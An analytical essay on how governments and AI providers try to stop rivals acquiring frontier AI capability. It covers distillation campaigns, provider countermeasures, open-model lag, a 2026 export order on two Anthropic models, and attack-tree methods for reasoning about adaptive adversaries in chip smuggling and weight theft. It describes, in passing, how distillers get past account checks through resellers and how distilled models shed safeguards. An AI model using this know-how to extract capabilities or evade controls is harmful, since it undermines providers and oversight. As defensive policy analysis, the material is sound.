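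In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, made a similar accusation in a joint advisory. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and said they had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The advisory supports the claim that the campaigns took place, but not Anthropic's totals. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation as an attack on the country's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

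A provider can put several controls in the way of a distiller, roughly in this order:

1. Account checks. The provider finds out who is opening the account. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which people most often exploited to set up fraudulent ones.
2. Regional blocks. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.
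3. Usage monitoring. The provider looks for signs such as round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike.
4. Worse answers. The US agencies suggest that providers limit the depth of reasoning they give to suspected distillers, or quietly send their requests to a less capable model.

Account checks and regional blocks can fail together, because a distiller can get past both by buying access from a reseller that already has accounts in a permitted country. Anthropic says one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Monitoring is a different kind of check because it examines the requests themselves, which a false identity doesn't hide.

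The pattern is hard to see from a single account, though. Anthropic's totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic programmer might produce in a few weeks. The pattern appears when hundreds of accounts send variations of the same request.

Closing accounts one at a time may not achieve much either. The distiller needs a certain number of answers and keeps those it has already collected, so it doesn't have to start over when it loses an account. If the provider closed each account after half as many exchanges, the distiller would need 48,000 accounts instead of 24,000. At an invented price of $50 each, its bill would rise from $1.2 million to $2.4 million, which a company that wants a frontier model could probably afford. Closing a whole network at once sets the distiller back further, because it has to find another reseller.

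Giving an operator worse answers without notice has an advantage over closing its account, because the operator may spend months training on poor data without realizing that it needs a new account. The drawback is that customers whom the provider wrongly suspects also get worse answers, and they don't know to complain.

Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft* reports that American companies have begun to share information about distillation attempts. Once one provider has recognised a reseller's methods, the reseller may have less success with other providers.

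### What distillation leaves out

A distiller gets a different model that has learned to imitate the original on the kinds of questions it asked, not the original weights. If it collected answers about coding, it may get a model that programs well but knows no more chemistry than before. Anthropic also considers distilled models unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a defender could face a model with most of a dangerous ability and little of the original's protection.

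The distiller also does not learn how to build the original model's successor. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax depended on continued access, and a provider that cut off that access would leave the company with a copy that becomes outdated.

The number of chips a distiller needs depends largely on where it gets the model it trains on the answers. Suppose it collects 16 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, or 16 billion tokens in total, and its own model was originally trained on 16 trillion. If each token takes the same amount of computation, a single pass through the exchanges takes a thousandth of the computation used in the original training. Reinforcement learning takes more, because the model has to make many attempts at each task.

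Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips and that the campaigns therefore strengthen the case for export controls. This argument is fair for a company that trains the underlying model itself, but weaker for one that downloads an open model and trains it a little further, because someone else has already supplied most of the computing power. Downloading is then a step shared by two routes, since it can be a complete route on its own or the start of distillation.

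For a company that trains its own models, distillation is a partial substitute inside the training branch. It provides training data and some of the results of another developer's research. This can make a training run look cheaper than it was. The US agencies dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying it omits the true cost of the data obtained through distillation.

### Downloading an open model

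Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Such estimates measure how long open models take to match closed models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

Controls on every other route can deny a company only the abilities that open models still lack, so the lag between the best models and equally good open ones limits how long those controls can delay the company. Suppose controls would stop a company for twelve months from training, stealing or distilling a model as good as today's best. If somebody releases an equally good open model after four months, the company can download it, and the controls will have delayed it by only four months.

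This matters most if the defender fears a particular ability, such as help with a weapon. Once an open model has that ability, blocking the other routes no longer keeps it from attackers. If the defender instead wants to keep a competitor behind the leaders, a lag of four months can last indefinitely, because closed models keep improving too.

The lag also depends partly on the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba as the current leaders in open models, and the US agencies accuse both of distillation. If chip controls slow these companies, or if providers stop them from distilling, their next open models may arrive later or be less capable, which would increase the lag for everyone who relies on downloads. An analyst who treats the four-month lag as fixed will therefore undervalue those controls.

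A common objection to such figures is that benchmarks understate the difference in practical use. Many benchmarks consist of short, well-defined tasks, while real work often requires a model to get a long series of steps right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 82% of the time, compared with 54% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time. For a 100-step task, the completion rates are about 37% and 5%.

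Tests of Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 fit this objection. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its hacking ability in July 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about 60% as far as the leading American models, which reached 28.5. But it completed the whole attack only once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the most capable closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about twenty, and Kimi K3 on none.

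The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers of those models would get less help than the results suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and nobody can monitor or cut off a person who runs a downloaded copy. However, ten attempts is a small sample, and hacking is only one use. The results still make it plausible that controls on closed models protect more than a four-month lag implies, at least for long and difficult tasks.

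### Export controls on weights and on access

The US government has tried two ways of applying export law to finished models. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the government's list of controlled items, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to anyone in any foreign country, and BIS wanted American developers to store them abroad only under strict security.

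The entry did not cover open weights, so it had no effect on the download route. It would have affected theft only indirectly, through the security conditions, because thieves don't apply for export licences. It didn't affect distillation either, because a distiller collects a model's answers, not its weights. Exporters were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the entry. The department did not enforce the rule in the period before its formal repeal in November 2026.

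In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further with a private letter to Anthropic about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of the same model with more safeguards for general use.

- On 12 June the department required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model or gave any foreign person access to it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.
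- On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of partners at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.
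- On 30 June the department ended the controls on both models, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that they "are withdrawn".

The partial reversal of 26 June became complete four days later. The government said it was worried that hostile users would get around the models' safeguards, and it did not present the order as a measure against distillation. But while Anthropic had the models switched off, nobody could distil them through its service. The order did nothing about theft or open models.

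The order also left other providers' services open. Anthropic said that the bypass it was shown revealed only minor flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. If it was right, the order closed one branch under an OR node and left the neighbouring branches open, while cutting off every legitimate customer of the two models.

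Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often sends private letters of this type about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for an order that covered every foreign person.

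The letter also treated answering a user's questions over the internet as an export of the model. BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access in its opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court to argue that the department had exceeded its authority. BIS's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

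Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski advise these countries to negotiate guaranteed access and to keep open models in reserve in case an American provider cuts them off again.

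## Where the numbers come from when the adversary adapts

An attack tree needs probabilities for its lowest-level steps, such as a 0.5 chance of getting past a supplier. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks by testing several thousand and counting the failures, and the next batch will stick about as often if it is made the same way. Nobody can test several thousand chip smugglers, and even if someone could, the results might not apply to the next smuggler, who could find out which routes the tests covered and use another.

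An analyst may want to know how likely the adversary is to try a step and how likely the step is to work if tried. Fault-tree analysts don't need the first probability, because components such as valves don't choose whether to fail. People who borrow their methods are therefore tempted to treat an adversary's choice as another failure rate.

Suppose renting and smuggling each have a 0.6 chance of success, and past cases suggest that companies choose each route half the time. The government can afford one of two plans. Plan X cuts the chance for smuggling to 0.1 and leaves renting alone, while Plan Y cuts both chances to 0.4. (These figures are invented, like those in the other examples about AI controls below.)

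| | Companies still split 50/50 | Companies see the controls and pick the easier route |
|---|---|---|
| No new controls | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Plan X | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Plan Y | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Plan X does not lower the risk against a company that looks before it chooses. It looks better with the fixed 50/50 split, where it seems to lower the risk by 25 percentage points.

Some companies may not notice a new control, or may be unable to switch. If a share *a* of all companies adapts, the average chance of success is 0.35 + 0.25*a* under Plan X, compared with 0.40 under Plan Y. Plan Y is therefore better if more than one company in five adapts.

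### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

Risk analysts debated this problem at length when discussing a US government assessment of bioterrorism. A 2004 presidential directive required regular assessments, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced the first in 2006, covering 28 biological agents. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that starts with an initial event and branches into the events that could follow. Experts estimated the probability of each branch, including those that represented the terrorists' own decisions.

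In a 2008 review of the method, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found mathematical errors and needless complexity. The council's main objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like natural disasters. It argued that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the problems.

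A chapter of the same review, the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, adds that the estimated chance of terrorists choosing an attack did not depend on how much damage the attack would do. It offers three replacements. The first keeps most of the event tree but has terrorists choose the most damaging branch at each of their decisions. In the second, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the worst attack, and the defender then limits the damage with what it bought. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

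These models mostly assume that the attacker tries to maximize the defender's losses. If the attacker has a different goal, the defender does better than the model predicts, so the assumption is cautious. The best-route rule for OR nodes in an attack tree is cautious in the same way, and it already calculates the attacker's route instead of taking it as an input.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the formula behind several US methods for setting priorities. The formula multiplies the chance of an attack (threat), the chance that an attempted attack succeeds (vulnerability) and the loss if it succeeds (consequence). One problem is that the chance of success depends on when the adversary chooses to act. If a customs post is staffed on half of all days, and stops every illegal shipment on those days and none on the others, a smuggler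 who ships at random gets through half the time. A smuggler who watches the post and ships only when it is unstaffed gets through every time.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) show that publishing an estimate can make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting the defender to be ready for them, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The attacker then picks the third, and the attacks ranked most likely never happen.

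Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker with two options. Attack A has a 0.3 chance of success and attack B a 0.6 chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut B's death toll to 100,000 and leave A's unchanged, or cut each to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, so B seems the obvious attack to choose and to defend against.

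But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which works 30% of the time. The expected deaths are then:

| | Attacker cannot investigate | Attacker can find out whether B works |
|---|---|---|
| Defend B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Defend both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Which defence is better depends on what the attacker can learn, even though both sides start with the same correct probabilities. For example, a company can learn by sending one small test shipment before committing its budget.

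In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended event trees whose probabilities come from expert estimates. They regard a probability of attack as a statement of the analyst's belief, based on the analyst's intelligence and experience. They say the analyst should estimate the probabilities given the current defences, and estimate them again whenever the defences change.

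Refusing to give numbers also has dangers. In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those responsible, meant a 65% chance, but the State Department had understood the phrase to mean a much lower one. When Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Ezell and colleagues also doubt that analysts can tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence and changed their plans. They would therefore show decision-makers the revised risk estimates alongside the original ones.

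In a later reply, Ezell called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox's *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) answers that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. It also quotes an evaluation of a US military system for predicting political crises. The evaluation found that simple models based on past values had high overall accuracy but missed the start and end of every conflict. A forecast that Chinese companies will keep renting chips has the same weakness, because it would be right every month until they switched.

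Brown had a stake in the argument because he and two colleagues had contributed the three-stage model to the council's review. The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, wording that left the department to decide which ones qualified.

The two sides disagree less about procedure than their tone suggests. Ezell and colleagues wouldn't defend leaving the 50/50 split unchanged after Plan X, because their own method requires a new estimate. The two sides still disagree about whether that estimate should come from experts or from a model of the adversary's choice. *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (Garcia and von Winterfeldt, 2016) takes a middle position. It assumes that the defender chooses the best action but that the attacker need not, and the analyst assigns probabilities to the attacker's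 likely choices that reflect how little the defender knows. For the two plans above, that would mean estimating *a* instead of assuming that it is zero or one.

For controls on AI, *a* is probably high. Export rules are public, whereas a terrorist group may never hear about a new stock of vaccine. Chinese companies were trying to reserve chips abroad a week before the November 2026 rule took effect. The doubt that Ezell and colleagues raise applies more to secret controls, such as giving worse answers to suspected distillers.

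### Routes nobody drew

A model of how the adversary chooses a route covers only the routes in the tree. The best remedy is probably red teaming, in which people play the adversary and try to win. The National Research Council describes it as a relatively inexpensive way for decision-makers to find out what they have overlooked about their opponents. It contrasts this with TOPOFF 3, a very large US terrorism exercise in which the defenders responded to attacks scripted by the organisers. A scripted exercise can test how defenders respond, but it is unlikely to reveal a new route.

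For AI controls, a government could give a team a budget and ask it to get access to 1,000 advanced chips for an imaginary Chinese laboratory. The team should not see the government's attack tree, or it may spend its time on routes the tree already includes.

Comparing two teams' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many routes both teams missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 12 routes and another finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12 routes, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all routes, its 10 routes imply a total of 15. Together the teams found 14, so about one is missing. If only 4 routes were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30 and the teams would have found 18, leaving about 12 to find.

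The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all routes are equally easy to find. Two teams of former customs officers will tend to think of the same routes, which makes the list look more complete than it is. One team of customs officers and another of cloud engineers would be a better test.

As the council notes, red teaming reveals weaknesses but doesn't directly show which defence is the best investment. The analyst still has to add the new routes to the tree and recalculate.

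### Records of smugglers who got caught

Court cases and seizures provide the most detailed public evidence about chip smuggling, but they leave out the smugglers whom nobody caught. Suppose smugglers use two routes:

| Route | Attempts | Share that customs catches | Seizures | Shipments that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air freight | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Sea freight | 400 | 5% | 20 | 380 |

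More than six times as many shipments get through by sea as by air, but officials see only the seizures, which make air freight look like the bigger problem. An analyst who uses the seizures to estimate how often smugglers choose each route will protect the wrong one.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If seizures at sea rise from 20 to 40, customs may be catching twice as large a share of shipments, in which case 360 get through, or there may be twice as many attempts, in which case 760 get through.

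The record includes some successes, because a scheme may work many times before it ends in court. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors say 74 servers had reached China before the Coast Guard seized the last 56. But the smugglers who were caught may have been unusually careless, or may have worked with someone who talked, so their methods are a poor guide to those of smugglers who are still operating.

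The best remedy is for inspectors to check a random sample instead of choosing where to look based on suspicion. Suppose 10,000 servers have gone to buyers in Southeast Asia. Inspectors pick 200 at random, visit the declared sites, and find that 6 servers are missing. That 3% rate suggests about 300 are missing in all, though with a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 110 to 640. If customs had also seized 20 servers on their way out, it would have caught somewhere between 3% and 15% of the diversions.

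The inspectors would have to switch the servers on, because replicas have allegedly fooled visitors. They would still miss chips that never appeared in the sales records.

Investigators can test an earlier step by posing as buyers. If they approach 50 sellers with a suspicious story and 15 agree to sell, the measured pass rate is 0.3. This is about as direct a measurement as an analyst can get. The real rate may be higher, since a professional smuggler probably has a better story than the investigators.

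### Adversaries with different easiest routes

Even accurate figures can mislead if they mix different adversaries together. A large state can spend years training a model or breaking into a developer's network. A small criminal group can do neither very well, but it might find an employee who needs money. Suppose both want the weights of a frontier model:

| Route | Large state | Small criminal group | Average |
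|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a developer's network | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Bribe an employee | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Train a comparable model | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |

Bribery is the criminal group's best route, and the group can't train a model at all, although on average training is the easiest route and bribery the hardest. If chip controls cut the state's chance of training a comparable model to 0.20, the state will break into the network instead, and its chance of success falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The group's chance doesn't change. If better vetting halves the chance of bribing an employee, the group's chance of success falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the state's stays at 0.60.

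The defender can fix this by drawing the tree once and labeling it separately for each kind of adversary, much as RAND scores each way of stealing weights against five classes of attacker. The defender can then decide which kind matters most, which depends partly on how many adversaries of each kind there are. With 20 such criminal groups acting independently, the vetting would lower the chance that at least one succeeds from 0.88 to 0.64.

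Brown and Cox show how badly a combined record can go wrong. In their hypothetical data, elite and ordinary attackers have each used two kinds of attack:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeed (50%) | 10 of 11 succeed (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeed (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeed (10%) |
| Everyone together | 505 of 1,100 succeed (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeed (11%) |

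B works better for both groups, but a defender who has only the bottom row will think that A is about four times as likely to succeed. A looks stronger in that row because elite attackers have mostly used A and ordinary attackers have mostly used B.

If the defender strengthens its protection against A and everybody moves to B, the defender might expect the overall success rate to fall from 29% to 11%. But if each group keeps its own success rate for B, the overall rate rises to about 49%. In a real case, 11 attempts would be very little evidence for the 91% figure, but a defender with only the combined record wouldn't know to ask whether the groups differ.

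### Acquisition paths in nuclear safeguards

The closest working precedent for an attack graph of AI controls is acquisition path analysis, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to plan its inspections. The agency checks that countries keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Its analysts list the plausible ways each country could get material for a weapon. A country might divert material it has declared, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one, or import what it lacks. It could also combine these, for example by diverting uranium from a declared store and enriching it in a secret plant.

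From 2012, Listner, Canty and colleagues formalised this work as a weighted graph. Each node is a form of nuclear material, and each line is a process or transfer that leads from one form to the next. The weight on a line measures how attractive that step would be to the country, based on factors such as time, cost and technical difficulty. A computer can then list and rank the paths to weapons material.

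Critics of the agency's approach, including some member states, worry that its judgements are subjective and could become political, so that countries with similar facilities are treated differently. A graph makes the judgements easier to inspect, because a critic can change a weight and see whether the ranking changes, but it can't show that the weight was right. If two paths score 9 and 10 and experts differ by 2 points on a single step, the ranking depends on which expert the agency asked.

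The nuclear-weapons study by Brown and colleagues models how a country adapts more explicitly, although it concerns delay rather than inspection. After an opponent delays some tasks, the country can switch between gas centrifuge, gas diffusion and aerodynamic enrichment, and pay to speed up other tasks.

Left alone, the country in the study finishes its first weapons in 260 weeks. If the opponent secretly makes the best two "interdictions" and the country never reacts, the project takes 356 weeks. If the country sees both and adapts as well as it can by changing technology and moving money, the project still takes 348 weeks, so adapting recovers only 8 of the 96 weeks lost.

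In the two-route example at the start, adapting completely cancelled the effect of Plan X. Adapting does less here because the opponent's targets, such as cascade loading, have equivalents on every route. The study also helps the opponent a good deal by counting a delay to one task in each technology as one "interdiction", so a single interdiction can affect three tasks.

In separate runs where the country has a budget of $380 million, the returns from extra interdictions shrink quickly. One interdiction lengthens the project from 260 weeks to 316, and two lengthen it to about 350. With three, the best interdiction plan found gives 352 weeks, although the search did not rule out a plan giving as many as 374. Giving the country another $100 million shortens the project by about 10 weeks when there are two interdictions. The costs are fictitious, so these results illustrate a method and are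 not a forecast for any real country.

The method also assumes that each task's duration is known. In *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015) later studied a version in which task durations are random and the country tries to minimise the expected length of its project.

#### How AI differs from the nuclear case

Nuclear material has a mass that inspectors can measure. In the study, a programme making six weapons a year needs 250 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which takes about 68 tonnes of concentrated ore. The study notes that safeguards on the ore cover only imports and exports, and that a month's supply would fit on a small truck, so counting isn't foolproof even here. But if uranium has gone to a secret plant, an inspector who weighs what remains in the store may notice that some is missing.

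A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer can't detect the theft by checking for missing files. It has to detect the act of copying, through access records or unusual network traffic. If it misses the copying when it happens, a later inspection of the files may reveal nothing.

Chips are more like uranium because each one is a physical object that can be in only one place, so inspectors could compare deliveries with what they find in data centres. Acquisition path analysis therefore applies better to smuggling and renting than to theft.

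Stealing the finished product also saves more time in AI than in nuclear weapons development. Brown and colleagues consider a country that buys highly enriched uranium instead of making it. The country saves only a fifth of the time and still needs 208 weeks, because it has to build the infrastructure for turning uranium into weapons. A company that steals a finished model and already has a few suitable chips might be using it within days.

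### Ranges instead of single numbers

Few analysts could defend exactly 0.24 for smuggling, but more might be able to defend a range. The analyst gets a route's range by multiplying the low values of its steps together, then multiplying the high values. Each step's range should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Route | Ranges for its steps | Range for the route |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 0.4–0.6, 0.5–0.7, 0.7–0.9 | 0.14–0.38 |
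| Renting | 0.7–0.9, 0.8–0.95 | 0.56–0.86 |
| Theft | 0.1–0.5, 0.05–0.3 | 0.005–0.15 |

The high estimate for theft is thirty times the low one, but renting is still the route most likely to succeed, because its lowest estimate is above the highest for either of the other routes. A year of work on a better estimate for theft wouldn't change that unless it showed that the range was wrong. Brown and Cox make the general point that information has no value to a decision-maker if it can't change the decision.

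If a new rule lowers the chance of passing a data centre's customer check from 0.7–0.9 to 0.2–0.6, the range for renting becomes 0.16–0.57, which overlaps with the range for smuggling. The analyst can no longer say which route is easier, and a single best guess for each would hide that uncertainty.

The defender still has to choose what to do next. For cases like this, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. Suppose the government can either tighten the customer check again, to 0.1–0.4, or halve the chance of smuggling, but not both. If the company picks its best route, the worst case is currently 0.57. Tightening the check lowers it to 0.38, while halving the chance of smuggling leaves it at 0.57, so by this rule the government should tighten the check.

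This choice could be wasteful. If the true chance is 0.16 for renting and 0.38 for smuggling, the company will smuggle, and a stricter customer check will not stop it. Under the new rule, a better estimate for smuggling could change which route looks easiest, which it could not have done before, so a random check of delivered servers may be worth its cost.
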